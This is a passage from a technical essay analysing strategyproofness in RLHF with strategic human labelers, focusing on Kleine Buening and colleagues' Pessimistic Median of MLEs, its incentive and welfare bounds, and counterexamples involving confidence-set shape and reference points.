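This is consistent with the revelation principle, a standard result that any outcome people can reach by manipulating a rule can also be reached by a rule under which honesty is optimal. The honest rule takes everyone's true preferences and carries out the best manipulation for them. That works if an honest report contains everything the person would use to choose a lie, but here it does not. Labeler 3 knows that the weight is positive, but the algorithm cannot infer from an honest record of 12 out of 25 that it should exaggerate in the positive direction.

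### Lie or noise correction

The single labeler gains only by removing noise from their answers, which Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition counts as misreporting. Whether it really is misreporting depends on the source of the noise. Suppose a labeler slightly prefers short outputs but picks the longer one 45% of the time because of haste or misreading. Slowing down and picking the shorter output every time would be exactly what the instructions asked. But the randomness may also come from real changes in taste, for instance because the labeler sometimes wants more detail for reasons that the features do not capture. Always picking the shorter output would then contradict what the labeler actually preferred in 45% of the comparisons. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases because the recorded answers are the same.

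One could instead define a truthful answer as naming the output with the higher true reward. Honesty would then be optimal in the one-feature example, but labelers with weights of 0.01 and 10 would answer identically, so answers would no longer show how strongly anyone feels. Unlike the median rule on a box, a rule that maximizes welfare requires this information.

This definition does not remove the incentive when there are several features, either. The labeler with weights of 2 and 0.2 would honestly pick the output with more of the first feature in all 100 pairs, so the algorithm would get no information about the second. The labeler would still do better by answering as if both weights were 2. This is harder to excuse as noise correction, because in half of the pairs the labeler would then choose at random between outputs whose rewards differ by 1.8.

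Exaggeration also requires labelers to know more about their preferences than their answers reveal. A labeler who finds out whether they like a feature only by comparing outputs doesn't know in which direction to exaggerate.

### Reports that feed an estimator

Statisticians and economists studied how to make estimates from self-interested reports long before RLHF. In most of this work, as in the earlier example of ratings from 0 to 10, people exaggerate to pull an average toward their own view, and taking the median removes the incentive. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, give the example of a building whose temperature depends on what its occupants say they want. Their model also includes sampling error, because it estimates the population average from a random sample of occupants. This error gives nobody a reason to lie, because all respondents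 know their own ideal temperature and report it as an exact number.

*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) extended the idea to fitting functions. Each person labels some points and wants the fitted function to match their own view. If each person cares about a single point, choosing the function with the smallest total absolute error is strategyproof, even against coalitions, provided that the candidate functions form a convex set and a fixed rule breaks ties. Minimizing squared error is not strategyproof, because fitting a constant then means taking the average, which a person can pull toward their own view by exaggerating.

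The problem is closer to RLHF when each agent labels several points. In an example by Dekel and colleagues, one agent's true labels are 1, 1 and 0, and another's are 0, 0 and 1. The algorithm fits a constant to all six labels by minimizing absolute error, and it breaks the resulting tie in favor of 0. If the first agent reports its 0 as a 1, the algorithm chooses 1, and that agent's average error on its true labels falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Like an exaggerating labeler, this agent gains by making mixed labels look unanimous.

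The remedy they propose, "project-and-fit", does this for every agent. It finds the best fit for each agent separately, replaces the agent's labels with that fit, and then fits the combined data. For constants, it takes the median of the agents' medians and is strategyproof. Its total error can be up to three times the minimum, and they prove that no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee less. The method is not strategyproof even for straight lines, and they give an example in which an agent reduces its average error from 5/8 to 1/2 by changing one label.

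Like project-and-fit, the median of MLEs fits each labeler first and then takes a median. Project-and-fit is exactly strategyproof in its setting because agents want the function that best fits their own recorded labels. But labelers in RLHF want the policy that is best for their true parameter, and their recorded labels may indicate the opposite preference.

Dekel and colleagues also address this gap. In their most general model, an agent cares about a whole distribution of points, but the algorithm asks for labels on only a random sample. Suppose an agent's correct label is 1 for 55% of points and 0 for the rest, and the algorithm fits a constant to a sample of 25. About 31% of the time, the sample contains more zeros than ones, and the algorithm chooses 0 although 1 would suit the agent better. The agent can prevent this by labeling some of the zeros as ones. The odds are the same as in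 the one-feature example, and again the agent has a reason to misreport even when no one else is labeling.

Dekel and colleagues prove that if the error measured on the sample is always within ε/2 of the true error, a rule that is strategyproof for the sample is ε-strategyproof overall. The measured error may be off by up to ε/2 for the truthful report and another ε/2 for the false one, so lying can gain at most ε. The number of labels needed grows as 1/ε², so with n labels the possible gain shrinks as 1/√n, as it does for the median of MLEs. They consider this good enough, assuming people would not bother to lie for a very small gain. That argument carries over to RLHF if exaggerating takes effort, but it is weaker if exaggerating just means answering every similar pair the same way, which may be easier than answering truthfully.

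More recent research on regression has mostly assumed exact reports and studied how much accuracy a rule must give up to keep agents honest. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that, for a model with d coefficients, the best deterministic strategyproof rule can have up to d + 1 times the smallest possible squared error, regardless of the number of agents. By contrast, the incentive to exaggerate under the median of MLEs shrinks as each labeler answers more comparisons.

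How quickly the gain from misreporting shrinks depends on how the algorithm chooses its queries. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) covers an analyst who learns a person's beliefs by choosing each query based on earlier answers, and who tolerates a small gain τ from misreporting. The number of queries needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. With noisy answers to a fixed list of comparisons, it grows as 1/τ².

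Economists have also studied what happens when people are unsure of their own preferences. The standard setting is facility location, in which people report where on a line they would like a facility, such as a school, and each wants it as close as possible to their ideal point. In *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information*, Menon and Larson (2019) assume that people know only an interval of length at most δ that contains their ideal point. If a person's strategy has to be best for every point in the interval, no deterministic rule has a better worst-case guarantee than always building in the same place. If people instead minimize their worst-case regret, one rule keeps the average distance from people's ideal points within 3δ/4 of the best achievable guarantee.

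Menon and Larson contrast this with earlier work by Nathanael Hyafil and Craig Boutilier, in which people know their preferences fully but the mechanism receives only partial information about them. RLHF with strategic labelers is a problem of this second kind. Hyafil and Boutilier's mechanisms are approximately truthful, but they use payments.

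## The Pessimistic Median of MLEs and its guarantees

Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses no payments. It limits labelers' incentive to misreport without eliminating it, and the limit tightens as labelers answer more comparisons. Their case for the algorithm is entirely mathematical. The March 2025 preprint contains no experiments, and they mention none in the abstract of the NeurIPS version, where they make the same claims.

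### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm works from the recorded answers, and it knows which features each policy would produce. It takes five steps:

1. For each labeler, compute the MLE from that labeler's answers alone.
2. Around each MLE, form the confidence ellipsoid, which contains every θ within a distance f of the MLE, as measured with the matrix Σ.
3. Pick one parameter from each ellipsoid and take the median feature by feature. Collect the medians from all possible picks into one set.
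4. For each policy, find its lowest value over that set, where the value is the inner product of the median and the policy's feature vector z.
5. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The three labelers from the earlier example have parameters (0.6, −0.2), (−0.1, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.4). When the algorithm observed these exactly, the medians were 0.3 and 0.4 and it chose z = (1, 1). Now suppose it has to estimate them, and the MLEs happen to equal the true parameters. Suppose also that f is 0.15, which takes about 270 comparisons per labeler if δ is 5% and the constant factor in f is 1. In every pair, the outputs differ by one unit on feature 1 but only 0.2 on feature 2, and the two differences are uncorrelated, so the diagonal entries of Σ are 1 and 0.04. Along each feature, the ellipsoid extends by f divided by the square root of that feature's diagonal entry, so it extends by 0.15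 on feature 1 and 0.75 on feature 2.

| | Possible weights on feature 1 | Possible weights on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.45 to 0.75 | −0.95 to 0.55 |
| Labeler 2 | −0.25 to 0.05 | −0.25 to 1.25 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.15 to 0.45 | −0.35 to 1.15 |
| Median | 0.15 to 0.45 | −0.35 to 1.15 |

The median on feature 1 must be positive, but the median on feature 2 could have either sign. The policy (1, 1) could be worth as little as −0.10, if the medians are 0.15 and −0.25. (They cannot be 0.15 and −0.35 together, because both extremes would have to come from labeler 3, whose ellipsoid does not include that corner.) The algorithm chooses (1, 0), which is worth at least 0.15, because no other policy has a better worst case. The labelers' average utility is 0.27, compared with 0.50 from (1, 1), even though every estimate was correct. If the pairs had differed by a full unit on both features,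 the median on feature 2 would have ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 and the algorithm would have chosen (1, 1).

The lowest value in step 4 may be hard to compute. The set of medians need not be convex even though every ellipsoid is, and in this example it isn't. The preprint defines the minimum but gives no procedure for computing it.

### Why the algorithm is pessimistic

The algorithm runs after the labelers have finished answering, so it cannot collect more comparisons to check whether a policy looks good only because of an estimation error. It is also likely to encounter such policies, because searching for the highest estimated value favors overestimated ones. Pessimism is a common response to this problem. Mandal and colleagues likewise fit a reward model with confidence sets and then choose a pessimistic policy, but to guard against corrupted data.

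The benefit is easiest to see with a single labeler. Write z* for the feature vector of the best policy, and suppose the labeler's true parameter lies in the ellipsoid. The true value of the policy that the algorithm chooses is then at least its worst-case value. That worst-case value is at least as high as the worst-case value of z*, since otherwise the algorithm would have chosen z*. And the worst-case value of z* cannot be far below its true value if the labeler's comparisons cover z* well. Precisely, the loss is at most

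2f · ‖z*‖, where ‖z‖ = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

‖z‖ measures coverage, and lower values mean better coverage. It is the largest possible error in the value of z when f is 1. When the features are uncorrelated, ‖z‖ is the square root of a sum in which each term is a squared entry of z divided by the matching diagonal entry of Σ.

The loss therefore depends only on the coverage of z*. Poor coverage of other policies does not affect the guarantee, because it gives them a low worst-case value. An algorithm that maximized the estimated value would also need good coverage of whichever policy it chose.

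Pessimism makes the result depend on where each feature's scale has its zero. Suppose one labeler's weight lies between −0.19 and 0.59, as in the earlier example, and z can range from −1 to 1. The algorithm chooses z = 0, the middle of the range. If engineers relabel the scale to run from 1 to 3, the comparisons provide the same information as before, since they depend only on differences. But the worst-case value of any z is now −0.19 times z, so the algorithm chooses 1, the bottom of the range. Someone has to decide which policy counts as zero, and that choice affects the outcome whenever the data don't determine a weight's sign.

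### The limit on gains from misreporting

The main incentive result, Theorem 4.1 of the preprint, covers any labeler i, any false parameter and any data from the other labelers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from misreporting ≤ C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per labeler, d is the number of features, k is the number of labelers, and C is a constant that does not depend on n. The square root is the radius of the confidence ellipsoids, up to a constant. It grows with the number of features because there are more weights to estimate. It also grows with the number of labelers, because all k ellipsoids must contain the right parameters at once, but only logarithmically.

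The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" is slightly awkward because the gain is already an average over the labeler's random answers. Adding δ times the largest possible difference in utility turns the result into a bound on that average. Setting δ to 1/n makes this added term negligible and changes log(k/δ) to log(kn), which grows slowly.

The remaining symbol, κᵢ, is the uniform policy coverage of labeler i's comparisons. It is the highest value of ‖z‖ for any attainable policy, which is the value for the policy that the comparisons cover worst. Suppose there are two features that can each range from −1 to 1. If Σ is diagonal with entries 1 and 1, κ is √(1 + 1), or 1.41. If the entries are 1 and 0.04, as in the example with three labelers, κ is √(1 + 25), or 5.1. The limit on the gain is then 3.6 times as high, and bringing it back down takes 13 times as many comparisons.

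If a labeler's pairs never differ on some feature, Σ has no inverse and κ is infinite. Kleine Buening and colleagues make κ finite by adding a small number λ to each diagonal entry of Σ, but this also adds an error term of λB² inside the square root, where B is the greatest length a reward parameter can have. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, κ is at least 1/√λ. The new term makes the square root at least B√λ, so the product of the two is at least B. The bound therefore stays at or above the order of B no matter how many comparisons the labeler answers.

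The platform controls κ through the pairs it assigns, and a labeler's answers don't affect it. By choosing pairs that differ clearly on every feature, the platform can weaken the incentive to misreport without collecting more answers. Its choice of pairs can also give labelers different incentives, since each has their own κᵢ. The theorem requires the platform to fix the pairs in advance. If it chose later pairs based on earlier answers, a labeler could influence coverage as well.

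### How the proof works

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider three information cases. If the algorithm observes every parameter, each ellipsoid shrinks to a point, and it becomes the median rule that is exactly strategyproof on a box.

In the mixed case, the algorithm observes labeler i's report but has only ellipsoids for everyone else. If labeler i has a positive weight on some feature, reporting a negative weight can only lower the median or leave it unchanged, whichever parameters are picked from the other ellipsoids. Neither outcome helps labeler i. Since this is true for every choice of parameters, Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that it is also true for the worst one, so labeler i should still be honest. The argument treats each feature separately, although the ellipsoids link the features.

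When the algorithm must also estimate labeler i's parameter, the proof compares two policies. Policy A is the one the algorithm would choose if it observed labeler i's true parameter, and policy B is the one it chooses from labeler i's truthful answers. A lie can only change the algorithm's confidence set for labeler i, and by the mixed case, no confidence set produces a policy that labeler i prefers to A. So lying can increase labeler i's utility by at most the difference between its utility under A and under B, which is what a truthful labeler loses because of estimation error.

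The rest of the proof bounds this loss. With high probability, the ellipsoid from truthful answers contains the true parameter, so every parameter in it is within 2f of the true one. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, replacing the true parameter with any other in the ellipsoid changes A's value to labeler i by at most 2f times A's coverage number. A's worst-case value is therefore below its true value by at most this amount, and B's true value is at least its worst-case value.

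To connect the two, B's worst-case value to labeler i must be at least as high as A's. Kleine Buening and colleagues infer this from how the algorithm chooses B, but the algorithm maximizes the worst-case median, not the worst-case value to labeler i. With that step, the loss from estimation is at most 2f times the coverage number of A. But A depends on the other labelers' reports, which could be anything, so Kleine Buening and colleagues replace its coverage number with κᵢ, the highest for any policy. They call this replacement "arguably" coarse.

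### Why every policy needs coverage

Guarantees for learning from fixed data usually require the data to cover only the best policy, as in the single-labeler argument above. The incentive guarantee requires uniform coverage, which *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as every policy of interest being sufficiently represented in the data.

The two requirements can differ widely when features tend to occur together. Suppose the features are length and formality, and the two outputs in every pair differ by one unit in each. The longer output is more formal in 95% of the pairs and less formal in the other 5%. The coverage number is then 1.03 for the policy (1, 1), which makes outputs long and formal, and 4.47 for (1, −1), which makes them long and informal. The second number is larger because only 5% of the answers depend on the difference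 between the labeler's two weights, which is the value of (1, −1). The rest depend on the sum of the weights, which is the value of (1, 1).

If (1, 1) is the best policy for the group, a welfare guarantee can use the coverage number 1.03, because pessimism keeps the algorithm from choosing (1, −1) on weak evidence. But strategyproofness has to hold whatever the other labelers report. Some of their reports would make the choice between (1, 1) and (1, −1) depend on labeler i's answers, which contain little information about which of the two labeler i prefers. Labeler i can then benefit from replacing truthful answers with sharper ones, so the strategyproofness limit has to use 4.47.

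This difference disappears in the examples with uncorrelated features. The best policy on a box is a corner. If every feature ranges from −1 to 1, all corners have the same coverage number, so covering the best policy means covering every policy.

Kleine Buening and colleagues state in Remark A.5, without writing out a proof, that a weaker goal requires less coverage. The weaker goal is for honesty to be an equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each labeler when all the others are honest, rather than best whatever the others do. The others' reports are then no longer arbitrary, so κᵢ can be replaced by the coverage number of the policy that the algorithm chooses when all labelers are honest. If that policy is (1, 1) in the example above, the limit on the gain falls by a factor of more than four.

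The weaker guarantee, approximate strategyproofness, is less useful to a labeler who doubts the others. Every labeler may have a small reason to exaggerate, so a labeler can assume the rest are honest only if lying takes more effort than it is worth.

### How large the limit is

The constant C contains a factor of 1/γ, where

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

L is the greatest length of a feature vector and B, as before, is the greatest length of a reward parameter, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. 1/γ is about 5 when LB is 1 and about 22 when LB is 3. This factor grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences the rule must allow for.

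It comes from the shape of the logistic curve, whose slope at a reward difference of LB is γ. Raising a reward difference from 0 to 1 changes the answers noticeably, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases the chance of choosing the better output only from 95% to 98%. The stronger a preference is, the harder it is to estimate its exact strength from the answers. The figures of 5 and 22 may be too low, since two outputs with rewards of LB and −LB differ by 2LB. At that difference, the inverse of the slope is 9.5 for LB = 1 and 405 for LB = 3.

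The table gives the limit for two features, 100 labelers and δ = 5%, using the preprint's formula for γ and setting the rest of the constant to 1. The last column is the difference between the best and worst utility that rewards of this size allow.

| κ | Largest reward (LB) | Limit, 1,000 comparisons | Limit, 100,000 comparisons | Largest conceivable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 2 |
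| 5.10 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1.41 | 3 | 3.1 | 0.31 | 6 |
| 5.10 | 3 | 11 | 1.1 | 6 |

With 1,000 comparisons per labeler and the poorer coverage, the theorem's limit exceeds the largest possible gain, so it rules nothing out. Even in the most favorable row, reducing the limit to 0.1 takes about 50,000 comparisons per labeler.

Actual gains are probably much smaller. In the one-feature example with the plain median, about 46 comparisons were enough to reduce the largest gain to 0.1. The factor 1/γ is especially likely to overstate the incentive. It measures how hard it is to estimate the exact size of a strong weight, but on a box the policy depends mainly on the signs of the weights, and the algorithm almost never gets the sign of a strong preference wrong. The theorem is better evidence of how the incentive changes with n and coverage than of how large it is in a particular case.

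### The guarantee for social welfare

A rule that ignored everyone's answers would be perfectly strategyproof, so the algorithm also needs a guarantee about the policy it produces. Theorem 4.2 compares the learned policy with the one that maximizes social welfare. If all labelers are truthful, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

welfare loss ≤ C · √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) · maxᵢ ‖z*‖ᵢ

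where z* now belongs to the policy with the highest social welfare, and ‖z*‖ᵢ is its coverage number for labeler i's comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues state the same limit for labelers who follow a dominant strategy of exaggerating. Each labeler's comparisons need to cover only this one policy.

The term with k in the denominator arises because the algorithm uses the median parameter, while social welfare depends on the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the labelers' parameters as random draws from a population and argue that the median and the average of the draws approach each other as the number of labelers, k, grows. Quadrupling k roughly halves this term.

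However, the median and average of the labelers' parameters approach each other only if the population's median and average are equal on every feature, as they are in a symmetric population. The supporting lemma assumes only that extreme parameters are rare, which does not guarantee this. In the earlier example with weights of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1, the median rule lowered the group's average utility by 0.47. If each of those three labelers represents a third of the population, recruiting more labelers does not reduce that loss.

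The other term accounts for estimation error, and its factor of k makes it grow with the number of labelers. It vanishes only if n grows faster than k². With 100 labelers who answer 10,000 comparisons each, k/√n is still 1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take a million comparisons each. Taken literally, the formula implies that adding labelers eventually makes the guarantee worse. If the two constants are equal, the coverage number is 1.41 and the logarithms are ignored, the guarantee is best with about 5 labelers when each answers 1,000 comparisons and about 23 when each answers 100,000.

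The factor k seems to come from the proof rather than the algorithm. The proof replaces the labelers' true parameters with worst-case ones, one labeler at a time. Each replacement can move the median by at most that labeler's error, so k replacements add up to k errors. But if every number in a list moves by at most 0.1, the median also moves by at most 0.1, however long the list is. The factor is therefore unnecessary when there is only one feature. If the features are uncorrelated and all labelers see the same pairs, the same reasoning replaces k with √d. With a hundred labelers and four features, this makes the factor 2 instead of 100.

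No algorithm in this setting can make the worst-case loss fall faster than 1/√n, because every algorithm can lose on the order of √(d/n). With a single labeler, the median equals the average and k is 1, so only the ordinary estimation error remains. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their bound then matches existing bounds for learning from fixed human feedback.

If several labelers have the same reward parameter, the median again equals the average and the corresponding term disappears, but the factor k stays. Suppose ten such labelers answer 1,000 comparisons each. An algorithm designed for labelers who agree could pool their 10,000 answers, and its guarantee would be about 32 times as tight. Even without the unnecessary factor of k = 10, it would be about 3 times as tight. Each ellipsoid is built from only one labeler's answers, so the set of medians stays about as wide however many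 labelers agree, and the algorithm remains as pessimistic as with one labeler.

The theorem also implies that, with enough data, the algorithm's share of the best possible welfare approaches 100% as k grows, provided the best possible welfare is a positive constant. This is consistent with the result that a strategyproof rule can do no better than about 1/k of the optimum in some cases, because those cases violate the box assumption that this guarantee requires. The guarantee also requires the population's median and average to coincide.

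### Decisions with several steps

The results so far assume that the system produces one output per prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend them to Markov decision processes, in which a system takes a series of actions and each action can change the situation it faces next. A conversation of several turns is one example. Labelers compare two whole sequences of actions from the same starting point. The reward for a sequence is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so the algorithm adds up each sequence's features over its steps before comparing the two.

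The policy feature vector now averages features over all the situations the policy leads to. Computing it requires knowing how actions change the situation. The box assumption applies to these new vectors and is harder to satisfy, because an early action that raises one feature may rule out later actions that would have raised another.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 5.1 bounds the gain from misreporting with the same formula as before, but measures uniform coverage on the new feature vectors. Theorem 5.2 likewise bounds the welfare loss and again requires coverage of only the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues omit most of the proofs because the steps are nearly identical to the earlier ones.

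Having H steps changes the hidden constant much more than the visible formula. The exponents in γ become HLB and −HLB because the rewards of all the steps add up. If rewards at each step can be as large as 1, 1/γ rises from about 5 for one step to 150 for five steps and 22,000 for ten. To offset the increase from one step to ten, each labeler would have to answer about 19 million times as many comparisons. The growth stops if the total reward for a sequence stays within fixed limits, but then each step can contribute only a little, and a labeler's answers contain correspondingly less information about it.

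## How the width and shape of confidence sets change incentives

Under the plain median of MLEs, a labeler with a weak preference loses when the estimate of their weight has the wrong sign. They can also lose under the Pessimistic Median of MLEs when the estimate has the right sign, because the confidence set around it may be too wide to rule out the opposite sign. Wider sets make this more common and strengthen the incentive to exaggerate. The shape of the sets also matters because, in an ellipsoid, the possible values of a labeler's weight on one feature depend on their weights on the others. This can give other labelers a reason to lie even if the algorithm observes their own weights exactly.

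### Wide intervals and the neutral policy

Suppose again that there is one feature and the policy can set its average, z, anywhere from −1 to 1. If the median weight could have either sign, a pessimistic algorithm picks z = 0, the neutral policy, because any other z might be worth less than 0.

In the earlier example, labelers 1 and 2 have known weights of −1 and 1, so the outcome depends on labeler 3, whose true weight is 0.2. With 25 comparisons, the usual 95% interval extends 0.78 on either side of the estimate. It excludes 0 only if labeler 3 picks the output with more of the feature at least 18 times or at most 7 times. If labeler 3 is truthful, the count is at least 18 only 6.4% of the time and at most 7 only 0.6% of the time. The policy is therefore neutral 93% of the time, and labeler 3's expected utility is 0.012. If labeler 3 answers as if the weight were 3, the count falls below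 18 only about once in 75,000 times, so expected utility is almost the full 0.2. The gain from exaggerating is 0.19, compared with 0.12 under the plain median.

The same calculation for other weights shows how much pessimism adds:

| True weight | Gain, 25 comparisons, plain | Gain, 25 comparisons, pessimistic | Gain, 400 comparisons, plain | Gain, 400 comparisons, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
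| 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.032 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.188 | 0.009 | 0.096 |
| 0.3 | 0.136 | 0.271 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.393 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

Using confidence intervals instead of the plain median changes incentives most for labelers with moderate preferences. With 25 comparisons, a labeler with a weight of 0.5 rarely gets an estimate with the wrong sign, but honest answers leave the policy neutral 79% of the time. With n comparisons and 95% intervals, the largest gain from misreporting is about 2.05/√n, three times the largest gain under the plain median, and it goes to a labeler with a weight of about 3.3/√n. Reducing the largest gain below 0.01 takes about 42,000 comparisons per labeler, compared with 4,600 under the plain median.

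The designer also controls the width by choosing the confidence level. A higher level gives labelers more reason to misreport. Moving from 95% to 99.9% intervals, for example, raises the largest gain from misreporting to about 3.9/√n.

Intervals wide enough for the formal guarantees would make the problem much worse. The estimation lemma that Kleine Buening and colleagues use includes the factor 1/γ, which is about 5 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. With three labelers, 25 comparisons each, a 5% chance of failure and the lemma's unspecified constant set to 1, the interval extends 2.3 on either side of the estimate. Even a truthful labeler with a weight of 1, the strongest these limits allow, would then be treated as neutral 98% of the time.

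Adding labelers who agree does not help. Suppose 101 labelers all have a weight of 0.2 and each answers 25 comparisons. Under the plain median, z is 1 almost every time, because about 69% of the estimates are positive. The pessimistic algorithm chooses z = 1 only if more than half of the intervals lie entirely above 0. Only about 6% do, so the policy stays neutral although everyone wants the same thing. No single labeler can change this, so nobody gains by exaggerating alone. But if a majority exaggerated together, all 101 would gain 0.2. Strategyproofness covers only lies by individuals, so it does not rule out this kind of coordination, which could be as simple as a shared habit of answering decisively.

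### Where the neutral point lies

Neutral means z = 0 in these examples only because the scale runs from −1 to 1. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make the choice explicit. Their pessimistic algorithm for a single reward parameter subtracts a reference vector v from every feature vector and then scores a policy as

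(z − v)ᵀθ̂ − f · ‖z − v‖

where θ̂ is the MLE, f is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid, and ‖z − v‖ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the difference between the policy and the reference. A policy whose features equal v has a score of exactly 0, so v is the neutral point.

Zhu and colleagues introduced the reference vector v to improve coverage. Suppose one output has features (1, 1) and another has (1, 0). Comparing the two provides no information about the weight on the first feature, so without a reference vector, the coverage number of the first output grows without limit as the regularization term λ shrinks. But both outputs have the same amount of the first feature, so its weight cannot affect the choice between them. Setting v to (1, 0) brings the coverage number down to at most 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the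 data.

When labelers are strategic, the choice of v also determines how much each of them gains by exaggerating. Suppose the reference in the one-feature example is z = −1, perhaps because the current model's outputs have little of the feature. The algorithm then chooses z = −1 unless labeler 3's interval lies entirely above 0. If labeler 3's weight is 0.2, truthful answers lead to z = 1 only 6.4% of the time, and exaggerating gains 0.37. If the weight is −0.2, truthful answers already give labeler 3 the preferred policy 99.4% of the time, and exaggerating gains only 0.002. With the reference in the middle, a labeler with either weight would gain 0.19. Moving the reference to −1 leaves the average of the two gains unchanged, but nearly all of the gain goes to the labeler who wants a policy different from the reference.

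### What pessimism provides in return

Dropping pessimism would remove this extra incentive, but it can lead to a worse policy when the comparisons cover some policies badly. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible outputs in which choosing the policy that is best under the MLE loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the labeler answers. In the same case, the pessimistic algorithm's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

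On a box with uncorrelated features, however, pessimism does not improve the worst-case guarantee. If every feature ranges from −1 to 1, all corners of the box have the same coverage number, κ. For a single labeler, the plain rule overestimates the policy it chooses by at most f · κ and underestimates the best policy by at most f · κ, so it loses at most 2f · κ, the same limit that pessimism guarantees. The case for pessimism in the median algorithm therefore depends on correlated features, where some corners have much better coverage than others.

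Pessimism may also be unnecessary when training penalizes departures from a reference model, as RLHF usually does. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a penalty based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's output probabilities are from the reference model's. They proved that an algorithm can use its estimates directly, without confidence bounds, and still learn as fast as known pessimistic methods. If the data cover the best policy, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of it is proportional to 1/ε. This works because the penalty keeps each output's probability, under every candidate policy, within a fixed factor of its probability under the reference model, so an estimation error cannot lead to an extreme choice. In their simulations, the direct method did about as well as the more elaborate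 ones.

That analysis assumes honest answers, though. The earlier example with a penalty showed that a penalized policy responds to the size of the median weight, so a labeler can gain by exaggerating even if more comparisons eliminate all estimation error.

### How a disc rewards a known labeler for lying

Pessimism causes a different problem when there are several features. Truth-telling may not be exactly optimal for a labeler even if the algorithm observes that labeler's parameter without error and estimates only the others'. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it is, but a case with three labelers and two features is a counterexample.

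Suppose the policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The algorithm has the exact parameter for labeler A, (−10, −10), but only an estimate for labeler B, whose confidence set is a disc with center (0.6, 0.6) and radius 0.7. Labeler i's true parameter is (0.05, 0.05), and the algorithm receives whatever parameter labeler i reports. Because A's weights are always the lowest, the median on each feature is the smaller of B's possible weight and i's reported weight.

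B's weight on either feature could be as low as −0.1, but not on both features at once. Where the disc reaches −0.1 on one feature, the weight on the other is 0.6. If labeler i is truthful, the possible medians therefore include (−0.1, 0.05) and (0.05, −0.1), and the policy (1, 1) is worth −0.05 under either. The median (0.05, 0.05) is also possible. These three medians average to (0, 0), so every policy except the neutral one has a negative value under at least one of them. The algorithm therefore chooses the neutral policy, z = (0, 0), and labeler i's utility is 0.

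Suppose labeler i reports (0.2, 0.2). The two bad medians become (−0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.1), and the policy (1, 1) has value 0.1 under both. Every other policy has a lower worst-case value, so the algorithm chooses (1, 1). Labeler i's true utility rises from 0 to 0.1.

The argument in the preprint does not cover this case because it uses only the signs of the medians, and the lie in the example changes none of them. But the algorithm adds the features together before it computes the worst case, so a larger certain benefit on one feature can make up for a possible loss on the other. Labeler i's lie makes the benefit look larger, which works only because the disc rules out a loss on both features at once.

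The plain median would choose (1, 1) from truthful reports because B's estimate is positive on both features. The gain comes entirely from the uncertainty about B and grows with it. For discs centered on the diagonal, a labeler can gain up to 0.59 times the radius by lying this way, or 0.41 for a disc the size of B's.

This also means that Theorem 4.1, as the preprint states it, fails for some data from the other labelers. The theorem bounds the gain from misreporting by a quantity that depends on labeler i's own coverage, κᵢ, and is supposed to hold for any data from the others. Suppose i's comparisons cover both features well and their number keeps growing, while B's pairs differ so little that B's disc stays the same size. The bound then goes to 0, but i can still gain about 0.1. The theorem's constant cannot absorb this difference, because the example works with any weights below −0.1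 for labeler A, not only extreme ones.

To profit from such a lie, labeler i would need to know roughly where B's disc is, and labelers usually know little about each other's answers. But strategyproofness requires that lying not benefit a labeler even if they know the others' answers.

### A repair with separate intervals

The problem disappears if the algorithm gives each labeler a separate interval for each feature instead of an ellipsoid. If B's disc becomes a square, with each weight between −0.1 and 1.3, B's weights could both be −0.1, and the policy (1, 1) could be worth −0.2 whatever positive weights labeler i reports. The algorithm therefore stays neutral, so i gains nothing by exaggerating.

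This holds in general on a box when the number of labelers is odd. For one feature, let L be the median of the labelers' lower interval ends and U the median of their upper ends. The median weight can be anything from L to U, whatever the medians on the other features are, so the algorithm can treat each feature separately. With z between −1 and 1, the pessimistic choice is

- z = 1 if L is above 0,
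- z = −1 if U is below 0,
- z = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the algorithm observes labeler i's weight on this feature exactly, and the weight is positive. Both ends of i's interval then equal the reported weight. L is above 0 exactly when more than half of the lower ends are, and a truthful report already counts toward that majority. U is below 0 only if more than half of the upper ends are, and a truthful report doesn't count toward that majority because i's upper end is positive. So no report leads to a higher z than the truth does. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative weights. Because the features no longer interact, truth-telling is also best for their sum. The preprint's claim is therefore correct for separate intervals.

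The rule uses only the signs of the interval's endpoints, so the size of a known weight cannot affect the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly reduce each report to a vote for one side of each query, so that nobody benefits from overstating a magnitude.

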